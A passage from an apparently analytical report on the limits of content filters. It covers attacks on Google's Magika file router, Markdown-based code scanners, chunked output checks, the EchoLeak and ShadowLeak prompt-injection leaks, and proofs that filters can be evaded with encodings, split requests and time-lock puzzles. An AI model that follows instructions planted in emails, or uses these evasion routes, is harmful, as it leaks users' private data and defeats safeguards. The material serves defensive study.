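where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$ is low when the public network labels files correctly, $C$ measures how similar the two networks' gradients are, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. The public network stays accurate but becomes a worse guide to the private one. An attacker who trains further networks by the same method can recover much of what was lost.

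### Scrambling the input with a secret key

Google's deployed defence builds on the idea of hidden preprocessing. Before the network reads the 1,536 bytes, the system divides them into 96 blocks of 16 bytes and scrambles each block with a secret key. It does this with one round of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used encryption method. The round replaces, rearranges and mixes the bytes. Google trains the network on files scrambled with the same key, so the network never processes the original bytes.

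A network can learn from scrambled files because identical blocks always produce identical scrambled blocks. If many PDFs start with the same 16 bytes, their scrambled versions also start with the same block, and the network can learn to associate that block with PDFs even though it would mean nothing to a person.

Full AES has at least ten rounds, which would destroy too much of the pattern. Blocks of the same file type are often similar without being identical. In standard AES, two blocks that differ in one byte still share 12 of their 16 bytes after one full round, but probably very few after two, because the change has by then affected all 16. This is a likely reason why accuracy dropped significantly when Nasr and colleagues used more rounds. Accuracy also fell when they used a mode of AES in which each block's result depends on the blocks before it.

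The round of AES is meant to hide what the network will receive. One round would be a poor way to keep a message secret, but attackers already have the file. Without the key, they can't calculate the network's input, so they can't easily tell which bytes to change. Substitute models trained with other keys learn different patterns. A rough guess about which bytes the network reads can help an attacker, but a random guess at the key is very unlikely to come close, because an AES key has at least $2^{128}$ possible values.

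The step adds less than a microsecond per file, under 0.02% of the 5.77 milliseconds that Magika originally needed. Nasr and colleagues report that one round doesn't heavily affect accuracy.

To test the defence, they trained 512 substitutes with different keys and looked for changes that fooled all of them at once. With 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded against the private network 20% of the time. Some of those successes may not have transferred from the substitutes, because changing many bytes at random also causes some errors.

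This is a big improvement on 90% within 13 bytes, although the attackers in the two tests had different information. The comparison with the secret choice of bytes is less fair, because attackers in that test had up to 4,096 substitutes, eight times as many as in the test of the keyed step. Unrelated keys should make extra substitutes less useful, but the 20% figure doesn't show how well an attack with 4,096 substitutes would work.

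A government or a well-funded criminal group could train 512 networks, though this is far too much effort for ordinary spam. The original Magika took six days and 21 hours to train on a single high-end consumer graphics card. At that rate, 512 networks would take almost ten years on one card, or about five weeks on 100 cards. An attacker could probably stop training earlier, since Magika was already very accurate after the first few passes through the data.

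### Whether the router is still the weakest part

Nasr and colleagues aimed to make Magika strong enough that the router is "no longer the weakest link" in Gmail's defences. They did not try to make it impossible to fool. Researchers have worked on adversarial examples for more than a decade without eliminating them.

This is a sensible standard for a layered filter. An attacker needs only one way through and will usually choose the easiest, so the cost of an attack is roughly

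$$\min(k_{\text{router}}, \, k_{\text{detector}}, \, k_{\text{other}}),$$

where each $k$ is the cost of defeating one part of the system. Raising $k_{\text{router}}$ helps until something else becomes cheaper to attack, and after that it achieves nothing.

Gmail's router may no longer be the easiest part of the filter to fool, but Nasr and colleagues measured attacks on the router, not how hard it is to fool the PDF scanner or other detectors. Before the repair, an attacker could download an exact copy of the router. Now the best transfer attack tested requires hundreds of new networks for a one-in-five chance of success. Malware authors also have decades of practice at disguising code from detectors, so many would probably find that easier than attacking the router.

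The keyed step protects against transfer attacks, but someone who obtained the private weights and the key could still attack the network directly, much as the researchers attacked the public one. Google would then have to choose a new key and retrain, because the network's patterns depend on the key. If retraining still takes about a week, the expense would be modest for a company of Google's size.

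An outsider could also send files to Gmail and adjust them based on which ones it delivers. Nasr and colleagues report that attacking the target directly succeeds more often than a transfer attack, and they accept that a large enough search could get past the defence. Outside a laboratory test, though, Gmail shows the attacker only whether it accepted a file, not the network's probabilities, and every failed attempt gives Google a chance to notice the sender.

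Even without learning anything from Gmail's responses, attackers can try more than once. If each altered file had an independent 20% chance of fooling the router, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%.$$

The real figure could be much lower, because a network that resists one version of a file may well resist the next. But a 20% success rate per file is still too high to protect a particular victim from a patient attacker unless the other checks also work.

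The defence also does nothing about polyglots, since the router still gives each file only one label.

### The argument over publishing the weights

Keeping a router's weights private makes it harder to fool. While the weights were public, attackers could practise without limit on the exact network Gmail used, without sending Google anything suspicious. After Google retrained the network and kept it private, an attacker with one substitute network succeeded 35% of the time at ten bytes, down from about 90%.

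The same experiments weaken the case for keeping weights private, because attackers with more computing power recovered most of that advantage. Private weights delay an attacker with limited resources, but a system shouldn't rely on them alone.

In their launch announcement, Fratantonio and colleagues said they were publishing Magika to help other software identify files more accurately and to give researchers a reliable tool. Nasr and colleagues add that an open model lets researchers study a realistic system and develop better defences. Their own study is only partial evidence for this, because they worked for Google and got their test files from Magika's developers, so they could probably have studied the model even if it had been private. The argument is stronger for researchers outside Google, who would have had no access without the release.

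Nasr and colleagues similarly published the code for their defence but not for their attack. Universities can request the attack code. They couldn't share the training data because it is proprietary.

The keyed step is a compromise that makes the design public and keeps only the key and the final weights secret. Encryption works similarly, since anyone can read the AES standard and only the key is private. Nasr and colleagues conclude that having the public version of a network gives an attacker "no advantage" if the private version has a defence like theirs. Their results support this for an attacker with 512 substitutes, but can't establish it for every attacker.

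The compromise helps other Magika users less. By November 2025, people were downloading Magika more than a million times a month. Many of them don't use it for security, and a wrong label in a code editor does little harm. But anyone who uses the public weights to route files to malware detectors has the same weakness Gmail had before the repair. Such users could train a private network with their own key if they can collect and correctly label millions of files. A small company may find it more practical to treat Magika's answer as one clue and also run the detector that matches the file's extension.

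### Magika since the attack

Gmail's network now differs from the public one. Nasr and colleagues report that Gmail uses the keyed defence and that none of the attacks in their paper still work there. The public project has focused on other improvements.

Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (November 2025) describes the first stable version, which recognises more than 200 file types and makes finer distinctions, such as between C and C++. Google rewrote the program in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, which is useful in software that opens hostile files. It processes nearly 1,000 files a second on a recent laptop. Google couldn't find enough examples of some rare formats, so it used its Gemini model to create more by translating existing files from one format to another. The announcement doesn't mention adversarial examples or the keyed step.

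Google released version 1.0.3 of its *Magika Python Package* in May 2026, and Fratantonio and colleagues still describe Magika in the documentation as the router for Gmail, Drive and Safe Browsing.

The current public model from Fratantonio and colleagues distinguishes 214 file types. It reads 1,024 bytes from each end of a file, 2,048 in all, and no longer reads the middle. The code that prepares its input in Google's public release, *magika 1.1.0*, contains no scrambling step. Nasr and colleagues tested the older network, so their exact figures may not apply to this one. But reading a third more bytes is unlikely to solve the problem, because an attacker can still ignore most of a large file.

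Security companies are also building their own file sorters. *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification*, by researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike, introduces LABELER, a network that identifies text formats such as source code. It reads up to 4 kilobytes from each end of a file. Its average F1 score was 8% higher than Magika 1.0.1's, and it ran almost four times as fast. The researchers say it could be used to choose which malware check a file gets next, which would make it a router like Gmail's. They measured these gains on ordinary open-source files. Magika's 99% score also came from ordinary files, and it did not measure how easily an attacker could fool Magika.

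## Language-model filters that rely on Markdown, 2023–2026

A router like Gmail's receives a whole file, and many file formats begin with recognisable bytes. A filter on a language model's output has much less evidence of content type. The model produces a single stream of text in which advice, a Python program and a web address can follow one another, with no header or file name to separate them. The only type labels are the Markdown marks that the model itself writes around the code.

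It would be a mistake for a filter to accept a model's labels the way browsers accept a server's declared type when a site uses the nosniff header. A model's output depends on its input, which may include a request from someone trying to get past the filter or an email from a stranger, so the person the filter is meant to stop can influence the label. A model can also leave out a code fence by accident, and the user may not notice because the code is still readable.

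Model output also has several kinds of consumer. A chat window displays it, a coding tool may save it to a file, and an AI agent may run it immediately. A person can copy code from the middle of a paragraph into a terminal, where it runs the same way as code from a fenced block.

### How Markdown marks code

Under the CommonMark specification, the opening fence of a code block is a row of backticks or tildes indented by no more than three spaces. The closing fence must use the same character, be at least as long as the opening fence, and have nothing after it except spaces or tabs. Everything between the fences is literal text.

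If the closing fence is missing, a fenced code block runs to the end of the document, or to the end of the quotation or list item that contains it. Treating the unclosed block as ordinary text would require the parser to go back and read it again. MacFarlane saw "no real downside" to the simpler rule. That is reasonable for a program that displays text, since the worst result is text in the wrong font. But if a filter uses fences to sort content, a missing closing fence can change which detector examines the rest of the answer.

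Any text after the opening fence of a code block usually starts with the name of the programming language. Web pages commonly use this label to choose how to colour the code. CommonMark doesn't require programs to treat the label in any particular way, and a block labelled as Python is still valid Markdown if it contains JavaScript or a recipe. A filter that chooses its rules by the label can therefore apply the wrong ones, just as a malware scanner that trusts file extensions can misjudge a file.

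A missing fence can cause a parsing mismatch, and a false label can cause type confusion, sending the code to a detector for another language. Code can also appear with neither a fence nor a label, since Markdown treats lines indented by four spaces as code and a model can write a command mid-sentence with no marks.

Markdown parsers have handled ordinary code fences differently. In 2018 a user of the parser Marked reported that it displayed a fenced block as a paragraph if the label contained a space, while GitHub displayed the same text as code. The developers later brought Marked into line with CommonMark in a change titled *make code fences compliant (+ fix 1058)*. At least one Java parser recognises a fence only after a blank line, which CommonMark doesn't require. To settle such questions, CommonMark recommends a website that runs Markdown through more than 20 implementations to check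 whether most give the same result.

Developers who extract code from model output may use a simpler definition than any of these parsers. Rivet, a tool for building language-model applications, has an *Extract Markdown Code Blocks Node*, whose documentation defines a code block as text with three backticks on each side. Taken literally, this excludes blocks fenced with tildes and blocks with no closing fence. The node isn't a safety filter, so a missed block is usually just an inconvenience, but a filter built on the same definition would miss code that a chat window displays as code.

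### Code Shield

Meta released Code Shield with its Llama 3 models in 2024. It looks for insecure code, meaning code with flaws that an attacker could exploit, and can block it before a developer uses it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Code Shield as using static analysis, which examines a program without running it, and covering seven programming languages.

Code Shield is a small cascade. According to Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, the first layer searches for suspicious patterns within 60 milliseconds and passes anything it flags to a more thorough layer, which takes about 300. In 90% of cases only the first layer runs, so the average is roughly

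$$60 + 0.1 \times 300 = 90 \text{ milliseconds}.$$

Wan and colleagues reported that 96% of the code the detector flagged was insecure (its precision) and that it flagged 79% of the insecure code in the sample (its recall). They calculated both figures from 50 model-written pieces of code per language, which they had labelled by hand. The same figures had already appeared in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), so they apply to the detector as it was in December 2023, before Meta released Code Shield.

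The 96% would probably be lower in everyday use, because precision depends on how common insecure code is. Suppose 30% of the sample was insecure. The reported figures then imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the secure code. If only 5% of a company's code were insecure, the same detector's precision would be

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.79}{0.05 \times 0.79 + 0.95 \times 0.014} \approx 75\%,$$

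and one alarm in four would be false.

More recent results for this kind of tool are worse. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026), a study of attacks on ten code-writing models, found that fast static screens missed roughly two-thirds or more of the vulnerable output, while a language-model judge caught 71%.

In the misrouting calculation, the 79% is $d$, the share of harmful items that the right detector catches. It doesn't measure $a$, the share that reaches that detector. A static analyser can't catch code it never receives, so $w$ is zero. If a router found 90% of the insecure code in a chatbot's answers, the share caught would fall from 79% to about 71%.

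Code Shield may not need a router to find the code, though. It is now part of LlamaFirewall, Meta's larger set of filters, and Meta's *CodeShield* documentation lists eight languages instead of seven. In Meta's *CodeShield Scanner Tutorial*, a developer passes the scanner an entire chatbot message, a sentence of English followed by a fenced Python program. The scanner flags an outdated method of protecting passwords at line 7, which is its position in the whole message, although it is on line 5 of the program. The scanner therefore seems to have processed the whole message, including the English sentence and the fence.

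One example can't establish how the product always works, and Meta doesn't explain in the tutorial how the scanner chooses which language's rules to apply. Still, scanning the whole message is a good way to avoid boundary errors. It meets the equivalent of Chen's rule for email attachments, because the code detector receives every line that any consumer might treat as code, however that consumer reads Markdown.

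Whether this is practical depends on the detector. An average delay of 90 milliseconds would hardly be noticed in a chatbot, which often takes several seconds to write an answer, so there would be little reason to sort prose from code first. But the same delay would use up nearly all of the 100-millisecond target in *Persona Guardrail*, the study of a filter that checks every step an AI agent takes. Running a code detector on prose may also produce new false alarms, which Meta's published figures don't cover.

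### LLM Guard

LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit from the security company Protect AI, includes a Code scanner that lets developers allow or ban particular programming languages in a model's output. According to Protect AI's *Code Scanner* documentation, the scanner is "limited to extracting and detecting code snippets from Markdown".

The scanner uses a trained model to distinguish 26 programming languages, so a false label on a code block may do little harm. A missing fence is more serious, because the scanner may find nothing to extract when a program sits in an ordinary paragraph, and the model would then never receive the code. Protect AI doesn't specify which Markdown constructs count as a snippet, so a developer would have to read the source code or run tests to find out whether indented code counts.

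Protect AI published the scanner's speed, which helps developers plan capacity, but not its miss rate, the share of code it fails to find. The scanner took an average of 57 milliseconds for a short input on an ordinary cloud server, and less than 4 milliseconds with a graphics processor and optimised software.

Protect AI also supplied BanCode, a scanner for developers who wanted to block code altogether. It uses a small classifier to detect code in a model's output, and its description mentions no restriction to Markdown. The toolkit therefore contained two scanners with similar purposes that may have behaved quite differently on unfenced code. A developer who tested only fenced examples could have missed the difference.

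LLM Guard is no longer under development. Its last release came out in May 2025, according to Cankurt's review *LLM Guard*, updated in October 2026. Ben dates the project's archiving to 9 July 2026 in *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a post for the competing firm Grepture. People can still install the tool, so the Markdown restriction still matters for anyone who hasn't moved to another one.

### Palo Alto Networks and Amazon

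The security company Palo Alto Networks also began with code snippets. In March 2025 it described a feature that scans code written by language models for malware in seven languages: JavaScript, Python, VBScript, PowerShell, Batch, Shell and Perl. LLM Guard's Code scanner does not list VBScript, Batch or Shell. This may be partly because a malware scanner has to cover the languages that attackers use to control a computer, while LLM Guard's scanner enforces a developer's preferences.

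In July 2025 Palo Alto Networks added detection of malicious code in plain text. Its announcement, *Malicious Code Extraction from Plain Text*, says the service can find code in a prompt or response even if the code isn't in a traditional file format. The addition suggests that the company considered its earlier coverage incomplete. The announcement is weak evidence of how well the new feature works, because it gives neither the method nor an accuracy figure.

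The feature's name implies that the service still extracts code before judging it. *Detect Malicious Code*, an unofficial guide to the service, supports this by describing scan reports that list all the code snippets extracted from the prompt. A service that extracts code from plain text has to decide where the code begins and ends without using Markdown. Such a service doesn't depend on the model's labels, but it can still misjudge the boundaries. If it omits a line, the rest of the program could look harmless.

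AWS's *Code domain support* documentation for Bedrock Guardrails, the filters in Amazon's service for running language models, covers prose about programming, pure code and mixtures of the two. The content filter checks comments, variable and function names, text stored in the program, and the program's logic, along with any explanation around the code. This covers more than a scanner for insecure code does, because someone can write a threat or a sexual description in a program's comments without affecting what the program does.

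In one of Amazon's examples, a user's request to edit a program includes a bank account number in the English sentence and a person's name in the code. The filter reports both. A system that sent the English and the code to separate detectors could produce the same result, so the example doesn't show whether Bedrock sorts content first. Amazon publishes no accuracy figures with the example. Customers also need the service's Standard tier to apply the content and banned-topic filters to code, but they don't need it for the personal-information filter.

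| Product | What the developer says about finding code | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Code Shield | Scans whole messages, judging by one example | How it chooses a language's rules |
| LLM Guard's Code scanner | Extracts code only from Markdown | Which constructs count, and how much code it misses |
| Palo Alto Networks | Finds code in plain text since July 2025 | Method and accuracy |
| Amazon Bedrock | Covers prose, code and mixtures | Whether it sorts content first, and accuracy |

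None of the documents or studies discussed here directly measures how often someone could evade a filter by changing how code appears in Markdown. LLM Guard's stated restriction, the differences between Markdown parsers, and the record of similar filters for files and email only make a weakness plausible. A filter that extracts only fenced code might miss very little in ordinary use, if models nearly always add fences, but miss a great deal when someone asks a model to leave them out.

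A useful measurement could follow the web firewall tests by Akhavani and colleagues. It would start with code that the detector catches and confirm that the code still works for the recipient. Otherwise, a weak detector or a damaged program could look like a routing failure.

### Checking an answer in pieces

Most chatbots display an answer as the model writes it, which makes filtering harder because the filter has to approve the start of the answer before the end exists. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit for adding safety checks to language models, waits for the complete answer by default but also has a streaming mode that checks the answer in chunks.

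NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes a toolkit that checks a model's output in chunks of 200 tokens, the words and word fragments that the model produces one at a time. Each later check also includes the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, so the first check covers tokens 1 to 200 and the second covers tokens 151 to 400. This overlap lets the second check cover the whole of a harmful sentence that runs from token 190 to token 215, which would otherwise reach the filter as two fragments that might each look harmless.

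The overlap helps only with short passages. Suppose a filter recognises a harmful passage of $L$ tokens only if one check covers all of it. If each chunk has $c$ new tokens and $o$ repeated ones, and the passage is equally likely to end anywhere in a chunk, the chance that some check covers it completely is

$$P(L) = \min\left(1, \; \frac{c + o + 1 - L}{c}\right)$$

for passages no longer than $c + o$, and zero for longer ones. The table applies this to the default settings, to the same chunks without an overlap, and to two other configurations that NVIDIA gives as examples.

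| Setting | New tokens | Repeated tokens | 50-token passage | 100-token passage | 200-token passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 200 | 0 | 75.5% | 50.5% | 0.5% |
| Default | 200 | 50 | 100% | 75.5% | 25.5% |
| Low latency | 50 | 20 | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| Safety first | 300 | 75 | 100% | 92% | 58.7% |

These percentages are not detection rates, because a good filter often recognises harmful material from part of it and can also miss a passage it receives whole. But the table shows how quickly the protection weakens as passages get longer. The default settings guarantee complete coverage only up to 51 tokens, or about two sentences.

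NVIDIA's blog post about the feature, *Stream Smarter and Safer*, recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, and warns that 128-token chunks reduce the delay but risk missing violations that span chunks. Smaller chunks also require more computing. The low-latency configuration runs four times as many checks as the default and rereads 20 tokens for every 50 new ones, while the default rereads 50 for every 200.

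Code is especially hard to check in chunks, because even a modest program can run to several hundred tokens. A chunk from the middle contains no opening fence, so a scanner that parsed each chunk as a separate Markdown document couldn't identify it as code. The scanner could avoid this by recording whether a block was still open at the end of each chunk. NVIDIA's documentation doesn't describe any of its checks as depending on fences, so this is a risk for developers who add a fence-based scanner to a streaming system, not a known flaw in NeMo Guardrails.

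The order of delivery and checking matters at least as much as chunk size. By default, when streaming is on, NeMo Guardrails sends each chunk to the user before checking it. If a check fails, the toolkit stops the answer and sends an error message, but the user has already received the text. A 200-token chunk is about 150 English words, enough for a short set of instructions. The application can remove the text from the screen, but this doesn't help if a program has already acted on it or the user has copied it.

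In the same post, NVIDIA says that checking by chunk "ensures partial outputs don't expose unsafe content" but also that objectionable text may already have reached the user. The first statement is true only if a developer changes the setting so that each chunk must pass the checks before delivery, which delays every chunk slightly. That delay is probably worth accepting in an application that gives medical advice or executes the model's code, while the default is reasonable for a tool that suggests titles for holiday photos.

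### EchoLeak

Filters on model output also check for links, because a link can carry private data. A web address can contain almost any text, so if an assistant writes a confidential figure into one, whoever runs the server at that address receives the figure when someone opens the link. Images are riskier because many applications load them automatically.

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security reported a leak of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's emails and files to answer questions. They called it EchoLeak, and its entry in the public list of vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. An attacker needed only to email someone at the target company. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering an employee's question, instructions hidden in it could make Copilot put internal data in the address of an image. When the application displayed the answer,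 it requested the image and sent the data along with the request, without the employee clicking on anything.

Microsoft had defences against each stage of this. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public accounts, explains how these defences failed. A classifier that looked for hostile instructions in incoming text missed the email. A filter removed external links from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only some of the ways to write a link in Markdown. The application parsed Markdown differently from the filter, so it still turned the links the filter missed into working links and images.

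The last defence was a content security policy, a list of the domains from which a web page may load images and other material. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but the attack went through a Microsoft service that was on it and could fetch outside addresses on request.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to do anything. The details became public on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (high).

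Reddy and Gujral present EchoLeak as the first known use of hidden instructions to extract real data from an AI product in service, but the general method was older. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, in which a model puts private data into the address of a Markdown link. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), researchers reported an earlier vulnerability of this type in Copilot in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. The earlier attack required the victim to click the link. EchoLeak was more dangerous because it worked without a click, despite the filter that was supposed to remove such links.

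### Restricting what the application displays

Microsoft could update its filter to recognise the overlooked form of link, and any company in its position should. But this fixes one mismatch at a time, much like correcting an antivirus scanner's file parsers one by one. Microsoft would also have to check the filter against each new version of the program that displays Markdown, which might accept another form of link.

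Restricting the renderer, the part of the application that turns Markdown into what the user sees, avoids this problem. The renderer determines what becomes a link or an image, so a rule applied there identifies them the same way. If the renderer never loads images from outside the company, it doesn't matter how the model wrote the address. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon took a similar approach to a leak researchers found in Q for Business, its assistant for companies, fixing it by not rendering links at all.

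That fix is dependable, but it removes links that people often want to use to open company documents and check the assistant's answers. A less drastic rule lets the renderer display links only to approved domains. EchoLeak shows the weakness of this rule, because the approved list included a service that would pass requests on to anyone. One unsafe service can make an approved domain unsafe, and the owner of a large list may not know what every service on those domains does.

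Reddy and Gujral recommend combining several such controls: a limited subset of Markdown, approved addresses, a strict content security policy, and a company-run proxy for any images the application has to load. They assess eight types of defence against the stages of the attack. They expect four to prevent a leak that requires no click: lists of permitted addresses, a strict content security policy, a proxy that fetches only images with a valid signature, and human approval. They expect the other four to fail at that stage, including labels that separate trusted from untrusted text and monitors that search outgoing text for sensitive data.

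This ranking places control over network requests above better recognition of suspicious text. It fits what happened to Copilot, but Reddy and Gujral ran no tests to support it. The strict policy they assess is also stricter than the one that failed. To judge it fairly, someone would have to build a policy that a company could use every day and then attack it.

Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft also changed Copilot to remove embedded images and the overlooked form of link from outside content before the model processes it. This is a form of normalisation, like rewriting network packets before a monitor inspects them. The change makes it harder for an attacker to give the model a dangerous address to copy, but a model can also write an address that never appeared as a link in its input, so the renderer still needs its own rule.

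Restrictions in the renderer don't stop data from leaving by another route. In June 2025 researchers reported ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that can browse the web and, with permission, read a user's Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes how a crafted email could make the agent send inbox data to an attacker's web address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it could leave no trace in the user's browser or on their company's computers. Rules about displaying links would not have stopped it, because the agent didn't need to display anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, and there is no public evidence of victims.

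A renderer rule also doesn't address harm in the words themselves. Instructions for making a weapon are just as dangerous in plain text, and malicious code still works after someone copies it from a window that displays no links or images. A filter has to recognise this material by its content. Preferably, it should check the whole answer, or the request and the answer together, so that a misplaced code fence can't split the material.

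## Proofs about what text filters cannot catch, 2023–2025

A filter that receives a chatbot's whole answer still has to judge what the answer means. Two groups of researchers have proved that no filter can always do this, though some of their assumptions are more realistic than others. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) draws on the theory of computation, and *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography.

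Glukhov and colleagues describe a filter by the set $P$ of texts it permits. The filter passes on any text in $P$ and replaces any other text with a permitted one, such as a refusal. A syntactic filter decides by the characters in the text, for instance by searching for banned words. A semantic filter decides by meaning, so it can forbid advice on tax fraud in any wording. Most of their results concern semantic filters.

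### Predicting what a program will do

Language models write programs, so a filter may have to decide whether a program is harmful. Glukhov and colleagues apply Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no general procedure can decide whether a program has a given behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do.

The usual proof builds on Alan Turing's discovery that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Suppose a filter could always decide whether a program ever deletes a user's files. Take any program $Q$ and write a new one that simulates $Q$ and then deletes the files. The new program deletes the files if and only if $Q$ finishes, so the filter could be used to decide whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

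Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but argue that checking a program's behaviour is hard in practice anyway, as antivirus companies know. The theorem also allows a cautious filter that permits only programs it can verify as harmless. Such a filter would refuse some harmless programs but never release a harmful one. In *Position*, a revised version of the paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) concede that attackers may not be able to find or exploit the undecidable cases reliably.

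### Text that the recipient can decode

Another of their arguments works even for short texts. Suppose a recipient can reverse some transformation $g$, such as a cipher that replaces each letter with another. The recipient learns as much from $g(x)$ as from $x$, so a semantic filter that forbids one should forbid the other:

$$x \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; g(x) \notin P.$$

Glukhov and colleagues assume that the model can apply any transformation a user describes, and that the filter has no information about which ones the user can reverse. For any forbidden text $x$ and any permitted text $y$, some reversible transformation turns $x$ into $y$. Since $y$ might be an encoding of $x$, the filter has to forbid $y$ too. This holds for every permitted text, so the filter must permit everything or nothing.

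The proof's weak point is that it assumes the user knows a transformation they only might know. The transformation could just be a table that pairs "Happy birthday" with a secret recipe, and anyone who has that table already has the recipe. Glukhov and colleagues accept that attackers usually don't know which outputs a filter permits and would have to use a general rule, such as a cipher. Enciphered text often looks like nonsense, which a filter can refuse without decoding.

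Glukhov and colleagues also note that the result doesn't apply to a filter that checks the user's request along with the answer. If the request contains the rule for disguising the answer, the filter might detect it. The other two arguments, about programs and about combining permitted pieces, still apply to such a filter.

### Permitted parts, forbidden total

Suppose a company lets its assistant state the sales figure for any one region but forbids it to reveal the national total before an official announcement. An employee asks about each of the three regions in separate conversations, is told 40, 35 and 25 million, and adds them to get the national total of 100 million. Each answer followed the rule, so even a perfect detector would have allowed all three.

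In general, a forbidden text $w$ can consist of permitted pieces $e_1, \dots, e_n$ and a structure $S$ that combines them:

$$w = S(e_1, e_2, \dots, e_n).$$

Here $S$ is addition. Glukhov and colleagues call such requests "Mosaic Prompts" and give the example of a malicious program whose functions are each harmless on their own. The argument applies to syntactic filters as well as semantic ones. The company could forbid one of the regional figures, but then the manager who needs it for ordinary work couldn't get it either.

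The user still has to know how to divide the task and reassemble the answers. This is easy when the answers are three numbers to add, but for a complex task it may be most of the work. In an extreme case, a model allowed to write single letters could spell out any forbidden text, but only for someone who already knows which letters to request.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove that a filter which permits only two answers can leak any text, because the two answers can stand for 0 and 1. At eight bits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 requests, all of which would have to get past any filter on the user's input. The method is therefore hardly a practical threat, though the proof does limit what a filter can guarantee.

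The natural defence is to keep a record of earlier requests. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues that detecting this kind of misuse requires looking across a user's separate conversations. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that such monitoring can work when a service can tell which requests belong together, but not when attackers can keep retrying under identities the service can't connect.

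### A filter with less computing power

Ball and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a filter can't catch every hidden request by refusing text that looks enciphered, because a hidden request can look exactly like an ordinary one. Their main theorem covers filters on users' prompts and assumes that the filter has much less computing time than the model.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996 as a way to send messages "to the future". Anyone can open such a puzzle, but only after a set amount of computation. In the standard version, the solver starts with a number $r$ and squares it $t$ times, keeping only the remainder after division by $n$:

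$$f(n, r) = r^{2^t} \bmod n.$$

The number $n$ is the product of two large primes. Cryptographers believe that anyone who doesn't know the primes has to do the squarings one after another, even with many computers. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. For an $n$ of 2,048 bits, the shortcut needs roughly 4,000 multiplications, even if $t$ is a billion.

The proof also relies on the fact that language models choose each word partly at random, so a text contains some information about the random numbers used to write it. Ball and colleagues devised a way of choosing words that makes those numbers recoverable from the text without changing how likely any text is. They then replaced the random numbers with a puzzle that contains a harmful request.

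The main step of the proof shows that a filter without time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish it from random numbers, and so cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. If a fast filter could tell the two kinds of prompt apart, it could also quickly tell puzzles from random numbers, which would contradict the cryptographic assumption. The model in the theorem has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the request.

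The theorem also assumes that innocent prompts vary enough to hold a puzzle and that the filter accepts nearly all of them. Without the second assumption, a filter could succeed by blocking everything.

### How far the theorem reaches

For their proof, Ball and colleagues wrap an existing model in a program that checks every prompt for a puzzle, so the result is not an ordinary chatbot. In *Lecture 18*, notes from a 2026 MIT lecture by the paper's co-author Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) write that the theorem "does not say that an arbitrary deployed LLM" is already vulnerable.

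Ball and colleagues reply that an outsider who can't inspect a model needs a filter that works for every possible model, so one counterexample is enough. The argument is good for a regulator dealing with a company's secret model, but it matters less to a company filtering a model it trained itself. Ball and colleagues also warn against dismissing contrived weaknesses. In 2016, a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had seemed theoretical let someone steal more than $60 million.

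The theorem doesn't specify how large the computing gap between model and filter must be. If the model has time for $t$ steps, the theorem covers filters limited to well under $t^{\varepsilon}$ steps, for some unspecified $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. With a trillion steps, that means less than a millionth of the model's time if $\varepsilon = 0.5$, and less than about a sixteenth if $\varepsilon = 0.9$. A company therefore can't use the theorem to determine whether a filter half as fast as its model is safe.

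Ball and colleagues point out that filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect. Llama Guard 4, one of Meta's filters, has about 12 billion parameters. But the theorem limits the number of sequential steps, not total computation. A filter with a hundredth of the model's parameters does much less computation at each step but may need a sizable fraction of the model's number of steps, so its size alone doesn't show whether the theorem applies.

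In other versions of the theorem, the model shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key for attackers to use. These results cover every filter that runs in a practical amount of time (technically, polynomial time), including filters more powerful than the model. But they require the stronger assumption that the model cooperates with attackers.

Ball and colleagues also considered filters that rewrite prompts, as traffic normalisers rewrite packets. A hidden message can survive rewriting if its designer can build it to withstand that kind of edit, as some watermarks do. No known watermark survives every edit, so the result doesn't rule out a filter that rephrases each prompt thoroughly, though that might lose some of what honest users meant.

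### When harm is hard to recognise

Ball and colleagues proved that, for any model, there is an altered model and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the altered model's harmful answers from the original's harmless ones. This holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model.

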